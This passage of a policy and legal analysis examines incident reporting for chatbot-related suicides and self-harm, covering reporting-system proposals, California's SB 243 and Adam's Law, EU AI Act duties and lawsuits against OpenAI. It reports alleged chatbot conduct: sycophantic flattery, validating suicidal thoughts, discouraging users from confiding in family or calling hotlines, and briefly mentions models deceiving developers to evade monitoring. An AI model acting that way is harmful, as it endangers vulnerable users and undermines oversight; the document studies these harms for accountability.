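Wei and Heim set out seven design dimensions: the system's goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. Most of these overlap with Gailmard's six choices, but Gailmard's list doesn't include the system's goal. Wei and Heim write that a system can aim to learn from failures or to hold companies responsible for them, and that few systems do both well. People who expect a fine will keep quiet, and companies may keep fewer records if they fear a court will see them. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they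 would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery.

Wei and Heim suggest that several reporting systems may be necessary. A regulator could receive compulsory reports of deaths, while a body with no power to punish could collect reports of near misses. This seems right for chatbots, although legal protection for voluntary reports could hurt families who need evidence for a lawsuit. A compromise could keep a company's voluntary report out of court but let the family obtain the conversation log.

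Dai and colleagues describe a process they call aggregated individual reporting. Users and others affected by a specific system report their experiences with it, and an organisation looks for patterns over time and acts when the reports show certain kinds of problems. In the paper's hypothetical example, OpenAI collects transcripts and comments from ChatGPT users, finds that the newest model is dangerously sycophantic, restores the previous one and examines why its own tests missed the fault.

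Dai and colleagues argue that something like this happened informally in April 2025. People posted examples of ChatGPT's flattery on X, likes and reposts showed how widespread the problem was, and OpenAI noticed. Accounts of chatbot-fuelled "spiritual delusions" appeared on Reddit around the same time without a comparable response. Dai and colleagues suspect that individual stories are less persuasive than visible numbers, but acknowledge that delusions are also harder to fix. OpenAI retrained its model that October to handle delusions better. Even so, a fault that produces no funny or shocking screenshots could go unnoticed for much longer.

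The proposals also differ on who should receive the reports:

| Proposal | What companies must report | Near misses | Who receives or acts on reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gailmard and colleagues | Narrowly defined severe events, at first | Voluntary | Existing agencies, according to the type of product |
| Dixon and Frase | Incidents and near misses | Mandatory | A government agency or other outside body, with independent investigators for significant cases |
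| Wei and Heim | Mainly severe harm, with details to follow | Usually voluntary, without punishment | Regulators for enforcement, other bodies for learning |
| Dai and colleagues | No fixed duty, because individuals report | Included if someone notices them | The company, a business customer or an outside organisation |

Gailmard's plan to use existing agencies would avoid setting up a new one. It suits AI in a medical device or an aircraft, but not a general chatbot that a user talks to about suicide, because neither the FDA nor the Consumer Product Safety Commission clearly has authority over it. Dixon and Frase's independent investigators could fill that gap if Congress gave them access to company records. Access matters because sometimes too little is known about an AI system to tell whether someone misused it or built it to cause harm. This was true of 48 of the 200 incidents that CSET's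 *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* sampled at random from the AI Incident Database.

### One self-harm report

Suppose a 19-year-old man survives a suicide attempt after months of talking to a companion chatbot. His sister finds a conversation in which he planned to call a friend and the chatbot persuaded him not to. The chatbot's site rents its model from a larger developer.

The sister could report this to a public agency, and so could his psychiatrist, with his permission, but neither would have to. Once she complained to the site, the site would have to report a serious injury. As Wei and Heim suggest for complex AI systems, it could send a short notice first and the results of its investigation later. The notice should confirm that the site had saved the records. The developer would have to say which other sites used the same version.

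Before sharing the report widely, the agency would remove the names of the man, his sister and his friend, all places, and any details of the method. That might not be enough, because a long conversation about someone's life can identify them without a name. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymised data. Only investigators should see the full log, but other companies and researchers could get a summary with an age range, the model version, the length of use, the type of harmful reply and whether a safety classifier had flagged it.

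The agency would also need to give the case a number. Otherwise, reports from the sister, the psychiatrist and the site could look like three suicide attempts.

Only a central body could easily link this case to others. If four companion sites running the same model under different names each received two similar complaints, each site might miss the pattern, and the developer might never hear of the complaints. An agency could see eight complaints about one model, provided every report gave the developer's name for the model version as well as the site's name for the chatbot. It could also discover that the man had been using a second chatbot, which might have played a larger part.

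A single case of death or serious injury should be enough to trigger an investigation if the log appears to show the chatbot encouraging self-harm or discouraging the user from getting help. The agency should ask for a replay without waiting for a second case. Dai and colleagues' method could miss such a case because it is designed to find patterns.

The other trigger is an unusual number of less conclusive reports. Suppose the previous model's record, adjusted for the number of users, predicts four such reports a week. If the reports are independent, chance would produce 11 or more in about 0.3% of weeks. An agency that checked ten chatbots every week would make 520 checks a year and get one or two false alarms, few enough to investigate. News of a lawsuit could cause a jump too, so analysts would check when the events happened as well as when people reported them. They could also use the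 reporting ratio from drug safety to compare the share of a chatbot's reports that involve self-harm with the share for other chatbots.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

A drug tablet sold today is usually chemically the same as one sold last year, so a late report still describes the current product. But a company may replace a chatbot's model before anyone files a report. The model in Alice Carrier's case had been replaced by the time the case became public. Late reports can still help investigators understand a fault that newer models may share, but an agency would need reports within days or weeks to protect current users.

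Drug assessors can also compare doses, for example by checking whether people who took 40 milligrams did worse than those who took 20. Counting messages or hours would give only a rough measure of exposure to a chatbot, because one person may spend an hour fixing a spreadsheet while another spends it discussing whether to go on living. Users also help determine their own exposure, since they write half of the conversation.

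Chatbots also differ from medicine and aviation in who can file reports. Doctors and pilots have training and often recognise when something has gone wrong, but nobody with similar training normally watches a person talk to a chatbot. Pilots also have a personal reason to use ASRS, because it can protect their licences. Chatbot users lack that incentive, since they have done nothing that requires immunity. The closest equivalent to a pilot may be an employee of the chatbot company who reads flagged conversations and sees a dangerous pattern. A confidential channel modelled on ASRS could protect that employee from the employer.

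Chatbot companies, however, usually know much more than drug makers about how their product was used. A drug maker usually doesn't know who took a particular tablet, when they took it or what else they took that day. A chatbot operator usually has the conversation log and knows the model version. It can count how many people used a version and how often that version gave a certain kind of reply, and it can compare two versions in use during the same week. Some companies already study conversations on a large scale. Anthropic's Clio, for example, groups them to find unexpected uses of Claude.

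The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a CDC project that uses the medical records of large groups of patients, may therefore be a better comparison. Because the records show both who received a vaccine and who later fell ill, researchers can calculate rates of illness instead of relying on voluntary reports. A chatbot operator has the conversations, which are the equivalent of the vaccination records, but seldom learns whether a user went to hospital or died. Hospitals and death registries have that information but usually not the conversations. Combining the two would require identifying users, which is a serious intrusion when the conversations contain their most private thoughts. Researchers could begin with volunteers who agree to share both, although people in crisis might be the least likely to join.

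Operators could supply part of the missing information without identifying anyone. They could tell the agency how many people used each model version, how many conversations took place, and how many of those the operator's classifiers flagged. Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of such figures as an unsolved problem for AI reporting. The agency would need the power to check the numbers because, as Dai and colleagues point out, a company that runs its own reporting system can define the problem too narrowly or ignore what it finds.

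## Reporting duties that now apply to chatbots

California, New York and the European Union have laws that require AI companies to respond to users at risk, report certain incidents or keep records of them. None sets up an agency to collect every serious complaint about one model and look for patterns. Most also leave the company to judge whether an event falls under the law.

### California's yearly count

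The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, was signed in October 2025 and applies to companion chatbots. It defines these as AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, as well as some video-game characters and simple voice assistants. ChatGPT probably counts as a companion chatbot, because many people use it for company as well as for work.

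An operator may offer a companion chatbot only if it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the protocol must refer them to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website, but the law sets no minimum success rate for the protocol.

From July 1, 2027, operators must also report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The only figure in the report is the number of times the operator referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. The rest describes the operator's protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The law bars operators from adding anything else, so the report will not include deaths, injuries, harmful replies, complaints, the number of users or the model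 version.

Without those figures, the number of referrals is hard to interpret. Suppose 10,000 users of a site each express suicidal thoughts once in a year, and the site's classifier recognises 60% of these cases, leading to 6,000 referrals. The next year, the site installs a better classifier that recognises 90%, and it makes 9,000 referrals. The public sees a 50% rise, although the users are no more distressed and the site has become safer. Referrals would have risen just as much if the site had kept the old classifier and gained 50% more users.

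A chatbot can also give harmful replies to a user it has referred to a crisis hotline. Kristie Carrier alleges that ChatGPT first pointed her daughter, Alice, to crisis hotlines and later criticised them. If Alice had lived in California while this law was in force, OpenAI's report would have counted the referrals but left out the criticism.

New York's companion-chatbot law also requires a self-harm protocol. Operators must tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after, according to the law firm Davis Polk. California's law goes further by requiring the yearly report.

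McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that, as more states write such laws, technology companies are lobbying for wording that would exempt some of their main products. An exempt product would fall outside the definition and have none of these duties.

### How Adam's Law amends SB 243

On September 10, 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's protocol, yearly report and right to sue, but deletes the rules for users the operator knows are minors. Those rules required operators to tell minors they were talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content.

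Adam's Law replaces these rules with stricter ones that start on July 1, 2027. It sets no later date for removing the old rules, and most California laws take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them. California therefore appears to have neither set of rules for minors for the first six months of 2027. The gap may be a drafting accident. TechNet, an industry group, had objected that the bill overlapped with SB 243, and removing the older rules deals with that objection. Operators can keep showing the reminders during the gap, but SB 243 will no longer require them to.

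### What operators must do for children

Adam's Law covers users under 18. Before releasing a new or "substantially modified" companion chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. A modification is substantial if it materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it does it, and the operator decides whether a modification meets that test. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, so under this rule it might have decided that the update needed no new assessment.

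The law also regulates the product itself. By default, a child's account will have no memory across chats and no push notifications, and use will be limited to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, discouraging a child from confiding in an adult, expressing romantic interest or flattering the child excessively. The lawsuits against chatbot companies allege several of these behaviors.

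If the operator determines there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will engage in suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm. Or it can give the child a quick way to connect directly with a crisis helpline. An operator can comply without telling the parent, which protects a child who is afraid of a violent father but also lets the operator avoid running an alert system.

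The duty starts only when operators determine that a threat exists, which gives them some reason not to look closely for threats. A site that sends few flagged conversations to human reviewers will make few such determinations. But the law also requires a documented crisis protocol, so a prosecutor could argue that a site with almost no review had failed to maintain one.

### Saving the conversation

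California's preservation duty comes closest to meeting an investigator's needs. Once the duty applies, the operator must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years in a usable, exportable form. The operator must not delete the child's account during that time. It must also notify a parent, if practicable, unless it has already done so.

The duty to preserve the conversation applies when an operator has notified a parent of an imminent threat. An operator that offered the helpline instead has not given notice, so it may have no such duty. This is strange because the threat is the same in both cases.

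The duty also applies when the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on" the child's conversations with the chatbot. "Based on" could mean that the operator learned of the harm from the conversations, in which case a phone call from the child's mother might not be enough. It could also mean that the conversations caused the harm, and an operator that denied causing it could then argue that the duty never applied. A court would probably resist a reading that let companies destroy evidence, but it is safer for an operator to save the records as soon as a credible report arrives.

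Operators only have to keep conversations that indicate self-harm or a risk of it. The philosophical exchanges that Mathias Habib's family describes might not qualify, even though they are central to the family's allegations. The law also doesn't require operators to save the hidden instructions, model version or classifier scores, which engineers need to replay a conversation faithfully, and it can't restore anything the operator deleted before the duty began.

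Adam's Law gives parents no new right to read the saved conversations, though it explicitly leaves them free to request a child's personal information under California's existing privacy law.

### Two channels for complaints

From July 2027, operators that allow children must give third parties a public way to report incidents involving a risk to a child's safety. This would help a teacher, doctor or worried friend who has no account and no link to the conversation. The operator doesn't have to answer within a set time, investigate, or pass the report to the state or to the company that trained the model. A site that bans children doesn't have to provide this, even if some children get in by lying about their age.

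By January 1, 2028, California's attorney general must set up the second channel, a way for consumers to complain about companion chatbots. It will be broader than the operators' own because it also covers harm to adults. It could become the central collection point that chatbot reporting lacks. But the law doesn't require anyone to analyse or publish the complaints, and people who complain may not know which model a site uses.

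The California Senate's *A Victory for Children* describes the law as requiring an incident mechanism "overseen by the Attorney General." The final text doesn't quite support this. The attorney general runs the state's channel and can enforce the law against operators, but has no specific role in supervising the channels that operators run.

### Audits, penalties and lawsuits

Independent auditors will check whether operators follow Adam's Law, including whether they have an incident channel. Existing operators must have their first audit by January 1, 2029, and another every two years. They also need one before releasing a major change if their own assessment shows it would increase the risk to children. Operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, probably including many small companion sites, are exempt until 2032.

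The law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate law on registering AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), AB 1405 became law on September 9, 2026, so the shorter version should apply. Both versions have the same schedule. The operator sends a summary to the attorney general and posts a less detailed summary online. The attorney general can request the full report for cause but must keep it confidential.

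Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a site has no channel for reporting incidents, the total depends on which children a court considers affected. The maximum for negligence is $5,000 if the court counts only one child, whose mother had nowhere to report an incident, and $500 million if it counts all 100,000 children who use the site.

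Families can sue under Adam's Law over only some of its rules, such as those on crisis response, default settings and harmful replies. They cannot use it to sue over a missing incident channel, a failure to preserve conversations or a skipped audit. For example, a mother whose child was harmed could sue because the chatbot encouraged self-harm. If the site also deleted the conversation, she could not seek damages for the deletion under this law, though other laws might still help her.

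### What the legislature took out

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analyses the bill as it stood on June 25, 2026. That draft would have given the public much more information by letting people who used an operator's incident channel read other people's reports, which the final law doesn't let them do.

| | June 2026 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
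| Reports to operators | The public can read other reports | No public access |
| Notice to a linked parent | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm | As soon as practicable after an imminent threat, or a helpline connection instead |
| Audits | Every year | Every two years |
| Research access | Anonymised audit data for qualified researchers | None |
| Attorney general's yearly report | Required from 2028 | Not required |

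California could have required operators to publish the number of reports they received, sorted by type of harm and model version. Without those counts, a parent who reports an incident can't find out whether 50 others have reported the same thing. Counts would also reveal far less about any one child than raw reports would. There are good reasons not to publish raw reports, because classmates could recognise a suicidal child from a few details, and anyone could post a false story about a competitor's chatbot.

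Raising the threshold for notifying parents is easier to defend than removing the 12-hour limit. A rule based on "substantial risk" could have produced many false alarms, and parents who receive several may ignore the next one. But a company that has already identified an imminent threat has little reason to wait 12 hours.

### The EU's two duties

The EU AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems and for the largest general-purpose models. Both use the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes any death that an AI system directly or indirectly leads to.

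*Article 73* of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, the company responsible for it, to report an incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Sidhu and colleagues note that the report is due within 10 days at the latest for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Like the US reporting rule for medical devices, Article 73 doesn't require proof of what caused a death.

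Most chatbots, however, are not high-risk in the legal sense. The category covers certain regulated products and a list of uses. A therapy chatbot sold as a medical device might qualify, but a general chatbot probably doesn't become high-risk just because a user treats it as a therapist.

The rules for the listed uses will now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems with listed uses that are on the market by December 2, 2027 are covered only if their providers substantially modify them later.

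Article 73's reporting duty may already be in force, but it has no systems to cover until the rules that decide which systems are high-risk apply. Those rules are in the postponed part of the Act, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes as the first three sections of the third chapter. Article 73 is in another chapter, and most of the Act began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

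Guidance is unsettled too. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 covers only high-risk systems and predates the postponement. It contains little about the duties of a company that runs a general chatbot.

The duty for general-purpose models matters more for products such as ChatGPT. Developers of the largest models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the EU gained the power to enforce it a year later. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal points out.

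If a user in France died after months of conversation with a chatbot that ran on such a model, the developer would have to decide whether the chatbot had led to the death, even indirectly, and its lawyers might say it had not. The rule places this duty on the model's developer and not on a role-play site that rents the model, so the developer may never learn of the death unless the site passes on the complaint.

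Amendments the European Union adopted in 2026 give the AI Office more control when one company makes both the model and the product. If that product is high-risk, the company will generally report serious incidents to the AI Office, which will inform the national authority. The office can also order the company to explain its system and keep any records needed to check compliance, which could include conversations, hidden instructions and model versions. California's duty is narrower, but it applies automatically, so it doesn't depend on an official issuing an order in time.

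In November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The incidents in the news at the time mostly involved AI agents that had broken into computer systems. That month, an advisory body under the EU AI Act also discussed AI companions as a possible subject for future work.

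### Why one suicide may not count as a critical incident

California and New York have separate laws for the developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. California's SB 53 requires these developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

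A suicide after months of chatting sounds like a critical safety incident in the everyday sense, but it has to fit one of four descriptions in the law:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result. In a typical suicide case, the company itself was running the model for an ordinary customer.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. In SB 53, that means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack.
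- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured. A sycophantic chatbot can give dangerous replies while its developer remains fully able to change it or switch it off.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that increases catastrophic risk. Misleading a user is not enough.

Alice Carrier's death would therefore probably not be reportable under either law, even if everything her mother alleges is true. Sixty similar deaths might not be reportable either, because they would be separate events rather than a single incident. New York's legislators once considered a different test, which required death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. An individual suicide would not have met that test either.

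Illinois has passed a frontier AI law that also uses the term "catastrophic risk." The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* excludes from that term any harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

These laws deal with disasters, and legislators had reason to define reportable incidents narrowly, since an emergency office that received every complaint about a chatbot might overlook a report about a stolen model. But people who hear that a state requires AI companies to report "critical safety incidents" could easily assume that the term includes a child's death.

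### The duties side by side

The table includes duties that have not yet taken effect. "Public access" means access under the reporting law only, though news stories and court records can also make a reported event public.

| Duty | Trigger | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 yearly report, from July 2027 | None; covers all crisis referrals | Operator | California's Office of Suicide Prevention | Once a year | Yes, posted online |
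| Adam's Law incident channel, from July 2027 | Incident involving a risk to a child | Any third party, voluntarily | Operator | None | No |
| Adam's Law notice after serious harm, from July 2027 | Operator knows of a child's death or serious self-harm | Operator | Parent | As soon as practicable | No |
| California complaint channel, by January 2028 | Complaint about a companion chatbot | Consumers, voluntarily | Attorney general | None | Not required |
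| EU high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incident | Provider | National authority or AI Office | 10 days for a death, 15 for serious harm to health | Not required |
| EU largest general-purpose models, now | Serious incident | Developer | AI Office | Without undue delay | Not required |
| SB 53, now, and RAISE, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | State authorities | 15 days in California, or 24 hours in an emergency; 72 hours in New York | Not for individual reports in California |

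### An adult's case

Suppose a 40-year-old man in Sacramento dies by suicide in March 2028, after five months talking to a companion chatbot. The chatbot's site rents its model from a large developer. The man's brother unlocks the man's phone and finds that the chatbot showed the man a hotline number nine times that year, but also told him his family would be relieved if he were gone.

The report the site files in 2029 will include the nine referrals, but not the man's death or the chatbot's remark about his family. Adam's Law requires the site to have an incident channel only for risks to children, and the preservation duty doesn't apply to an adult's conversations. If the site deletes inactive accounts after 90 days, the log could be gone by summer.

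The brother can complain to the attorney general, who could investigate but doesn't have to. He should copy the conversation before he complains. The developer has nothing to report under SB 53, because no weights were stolen, no one lost control of the model and the death was not part of a catastrophe.

If the man had lived in Lisbon, the site would probably still have no duty to report, because its chatbot is unlikely to be high-risk. The model's developer would have to tell the AI Office if the model is one of the largest and the developer concluded that the chatbot had contributed to the death. But the developer would first have to hear about the case, and the brother may not know that the developer exists.

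### A child's case

Suppose a 15-year-old girl in Oakland uses the same site in April 2028, with an account linked to her mother's. One evening she writes that she plans to hurt herself that night. A classifier flags the message, and a reviewer decides the threat is credible and imminent.

The reviewer can alert the girl's mother. The site must then tell the girl that it is alerting her mother, save the relevant conversations for three years and keep the girl's account. If her mother reads the alert in time, she may be able to prevent the injury.

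The reviewer could instead give the girl a button that connects her to a helpline. Suppose she doesn't press it and goes to hospital the next morning. Her mother learns about the chatbot from a doctor and reports it through the site's incident channel. The site now has strong reason to believe that a child has seriously hurt herself, so it should save the conversations, although its lawyers could argue over the words "based on".

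If the mother thinks the chatbot encouraged the injury, she can sue under Adam's Law and complain to the attorney general. She can't see whether other parents have reported the site, and the site doesn't have to tell the state or the model's developer about her report.

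## What lawsuits reveal and what they discourage

A family that sues a chatbot company can obtain records that no reporting law would give them, such as internal test results and staff emails. But a company that expects lawsuits may write less down and share less of what it learns.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide on April 11, 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that over several months GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, according to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026). Fortune also reported an allegation that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were, but the company prioritised longer sessions over ending the conversations. To prove that, the parents need evidence of OpenAI's internal decisions as well as the chats.

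OpenAI responded in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said a "full reading" of the chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

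The number of referrals proves little, because ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and talked him out of accepting it in other replies. A jury would need to read the conversations in order. His earlier suicidal thoughts are a better defence, since they offer another explanation for the death. But under California law, a product generally counts as a cause if it was a substantial factor in the harm, even if it wasn't the only one.

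In February 2026 a judge grouped the Raines' case with 11 others, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). One judge now handles the disputes the cases share, such as which documents OpenAI must hand over. OpenAI supported the grouping. The Raines opposed it, perhaps because they had sued first and expected a delay. The order paused every case until a coordinating judge took over, and during the pause nobody could file a motion to force the other side to disclose evidence.

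By December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Raines' case had not reached a verdict.

### The other lawsuits

The plaintiffs' lawyers originally asked the court to group eight cases. Five concern people who died, and living users brought the other three. The lawyers blame the same features in all eight, including ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner and sycophancy. The plaintiffs could therefore all use the same documents and expert tests, though each must still prove that the chatbot harmed a particular person.

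Other cases are in federal court, including one about a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause that case in April 2026 because related state cases wouldn't resolve all its claims. State and federal courts could therefore reach different conclusions about the same deaths.

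The federal suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are partly about OpenAI's decision not to alert the police about the shooter, an 18-year-old who killed eight people there in February 2026. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026). It banned the account in June 2025, but the shooter opened another. Plaintiffs who sued later allege that public-relations executives overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. The chats can't show who is right, but lawyers can ask for the emails and question the executives under oath.

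State governments have sued too, including Florida in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming, especially to parents, that harmful products were safe, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. In November, California's attorney general sued as well, alleging deceptive safety claims and a public nuisance (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

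A state that proves deception usually doesn't also have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Proving that may be the hardest part of the families' cases.

### A lawsuit as an investigation

A family's lawyer must first stop the company from deleting records, usually by sending a letter that lists what to keep. For a chatbot, the list should include any safety flags and everything needed to replay the conversation. In the United States, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Unlike the preservation rule in Adam's Law, this duty covers adults' conversations. If the company deliberately destroys the records, a judge can tell the jury to assume they would have hurt its defence.

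The next stage is discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. Discovery can be fast in an emergency. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying she was in danger from an ex-boyfriend who would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. A judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give his chat logs to her lawyers by April 17, eight days after she sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

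Discovery in the coordinated cases will take much longer, because the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to go through terabytes of data and question many witnesses. Test results could show whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o on long conversations about suicide before releasing it. In depositions, where witnesses testify under oath before trial, lawyers could then ask who saw the results and why OpenAI went ahead with the release. Experts could replay the conversations if OpenAI still has the retired model and the judge orders access to it. Each side chooses and pays its own experts, so the judge may need to set common conditions for the replays, such as the number of runs and what memory is restored.

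The public may see little of what a lawsuit uncovers for years. Judges often issue protective orders, which let lawyers and experts read a company's internal documents but not pass them on. A family's expert could find a fault that still affects users and be unable to warn another developer about it.

### Access to a dead user's conversations

Relatives may need the company's help just to read the conversations. Mathias Habib's family told Focal News that they received no information for three months after Lebanese security forces began examining his devices.

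Most US states have a law on access to a dead person's digital accounts. An executor can generally obtain the content of private electronic messages only if the person consented or, in some states, a court orders it. Other digital files are easier to get. Legislators wrote these rules with email in mind, and a chatbot conversation isn't clearly a private message or an ordinary file, because only one of the participants is a person.

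The federal Stored Communications Act, which limits when companies can disclose users' messages, raises a similar question. OpenAI cited it when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats under seal. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She ordered the release of the logs on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. She refused to remove possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's replies to a user who had identified herself as a minor were central to the case.

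The ruling should give limited help to families who want logs. Corley was deciding whether the public could read records already part of a case, and she found that OpenAI had not justified keeping them secret. Another judge could still accept a better argument that the Act protects chatbot conversations. Relatives who want to read the chats before deciding whether to sue still depend on the company or on the rules for executors.

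### What plaintiffs have to prove

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contains the usual mix of claims. The table gives simplified versions of what each requires.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or the risks of its design outweighed the benefits | Tests against a safer design |
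| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a risk that it knew about or could have known about | Test results and complaints from before the injury |
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care | Emails about the release and the handling of flags |
| Negligent undertaking | The company took on a protective task, such as watching for suicide risk, and did it carelessly | Records of flags and human reviews |
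| Consumer protection | The company misled customers or treated them unfairly | Public safety claims and internal results |

The first two claims can be brought under strict liability, which means the plaintiff doesn't have to show the company was careless. In California, once a plaintiff shows that a design caused an injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This helps families, since OpenAI knows far more than they do about how much usefulness GPT-4o would have lost by being less sycophantic.

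Strict liability applies only to products, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. Courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, but a federal judge in Florida was willing to do so in a case against Character.AI, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. If OpenAI wins this argument, the families can still sue for negligence, but they would have to show that the company behaved unreasonably.

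Suicide creates another difficulty because courts have often treated it as the person's own independent act, which can break the legal link between a defendant's conduct and the death. Plaintiffs may answer that suicide was the danger the company should have guarded against. According to Reason (2026), plaintiffs in four of the original coordinated cases also rely on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The requirement that the act be deliberate is a problem for them because a model may write an encouraging reply that nobody at the company intended.

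### Earlier complaints as evidence

Reports from other users can show that a company knew of a risk. Paul Hebert, who sued in May 2026 over psychological harm, alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four suicide notifications in 2025, according to Tech Observer. If he can produce dated copies, they would be evidence of what OpenAI had been told.

A plaintiff could also use reports from strangers. A court might not accept a stranger's email as proof that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm, because the defence can't question the writer. But the email can still prove that OpenAI received a warning, which is useful if it described a similar problem and arrived before the injury. Suppose 40 people complain in March that a chatbot discourages them from calling hotlines, and a user dies in June after similar replies. The complaints would make it hard for the company to argue that the risk was unforeseeable,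 even if some of the 40 were mistaken.

Monitoring also creates evidence of what a company knew. OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and was not obliged to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI had already flagged and banned an account. This could tempt companies to monitor less, but doing so would give them only limited protection, because plaintiffs can also argue that a company should have known.

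### Does liability discourage repairs and candour?

A company might put off repairing a chatbot if it thought a jury would treat the repair as an admission of fault. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a repair made after the injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. A judge may still allow the evidence for another purpose, such as showing that a safer design was possible if the company denies it.

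California's rule is narrower. It excludes evidence of later repairs when offered to prove negligence or other blameworthy conduct, but in 1974 the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* that it does not apply to strict liability. The court reasoned that a mass producer would not risk many more lawsuits by leaving a product dangerous just to keep one plaintiff from mentioning the repair. The Raines may be able to use OpenAI's later safety changes to support their strict-liability claims. If the court hearing their case decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, they would probably lose those claims and, with them, this exception.

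Whether these rules exclude a repair also depends on when it was made. OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in late April 2025, after Adam Raine's death but more than two months before Alice Carrier's. Neither rule would exclude the rollback in Carrier's mother's case, because it came before her daughter's death. Her lawyers could use OpenAI's public explanation of the episode to argue that the company already knew how dangerous sycophancy could be.

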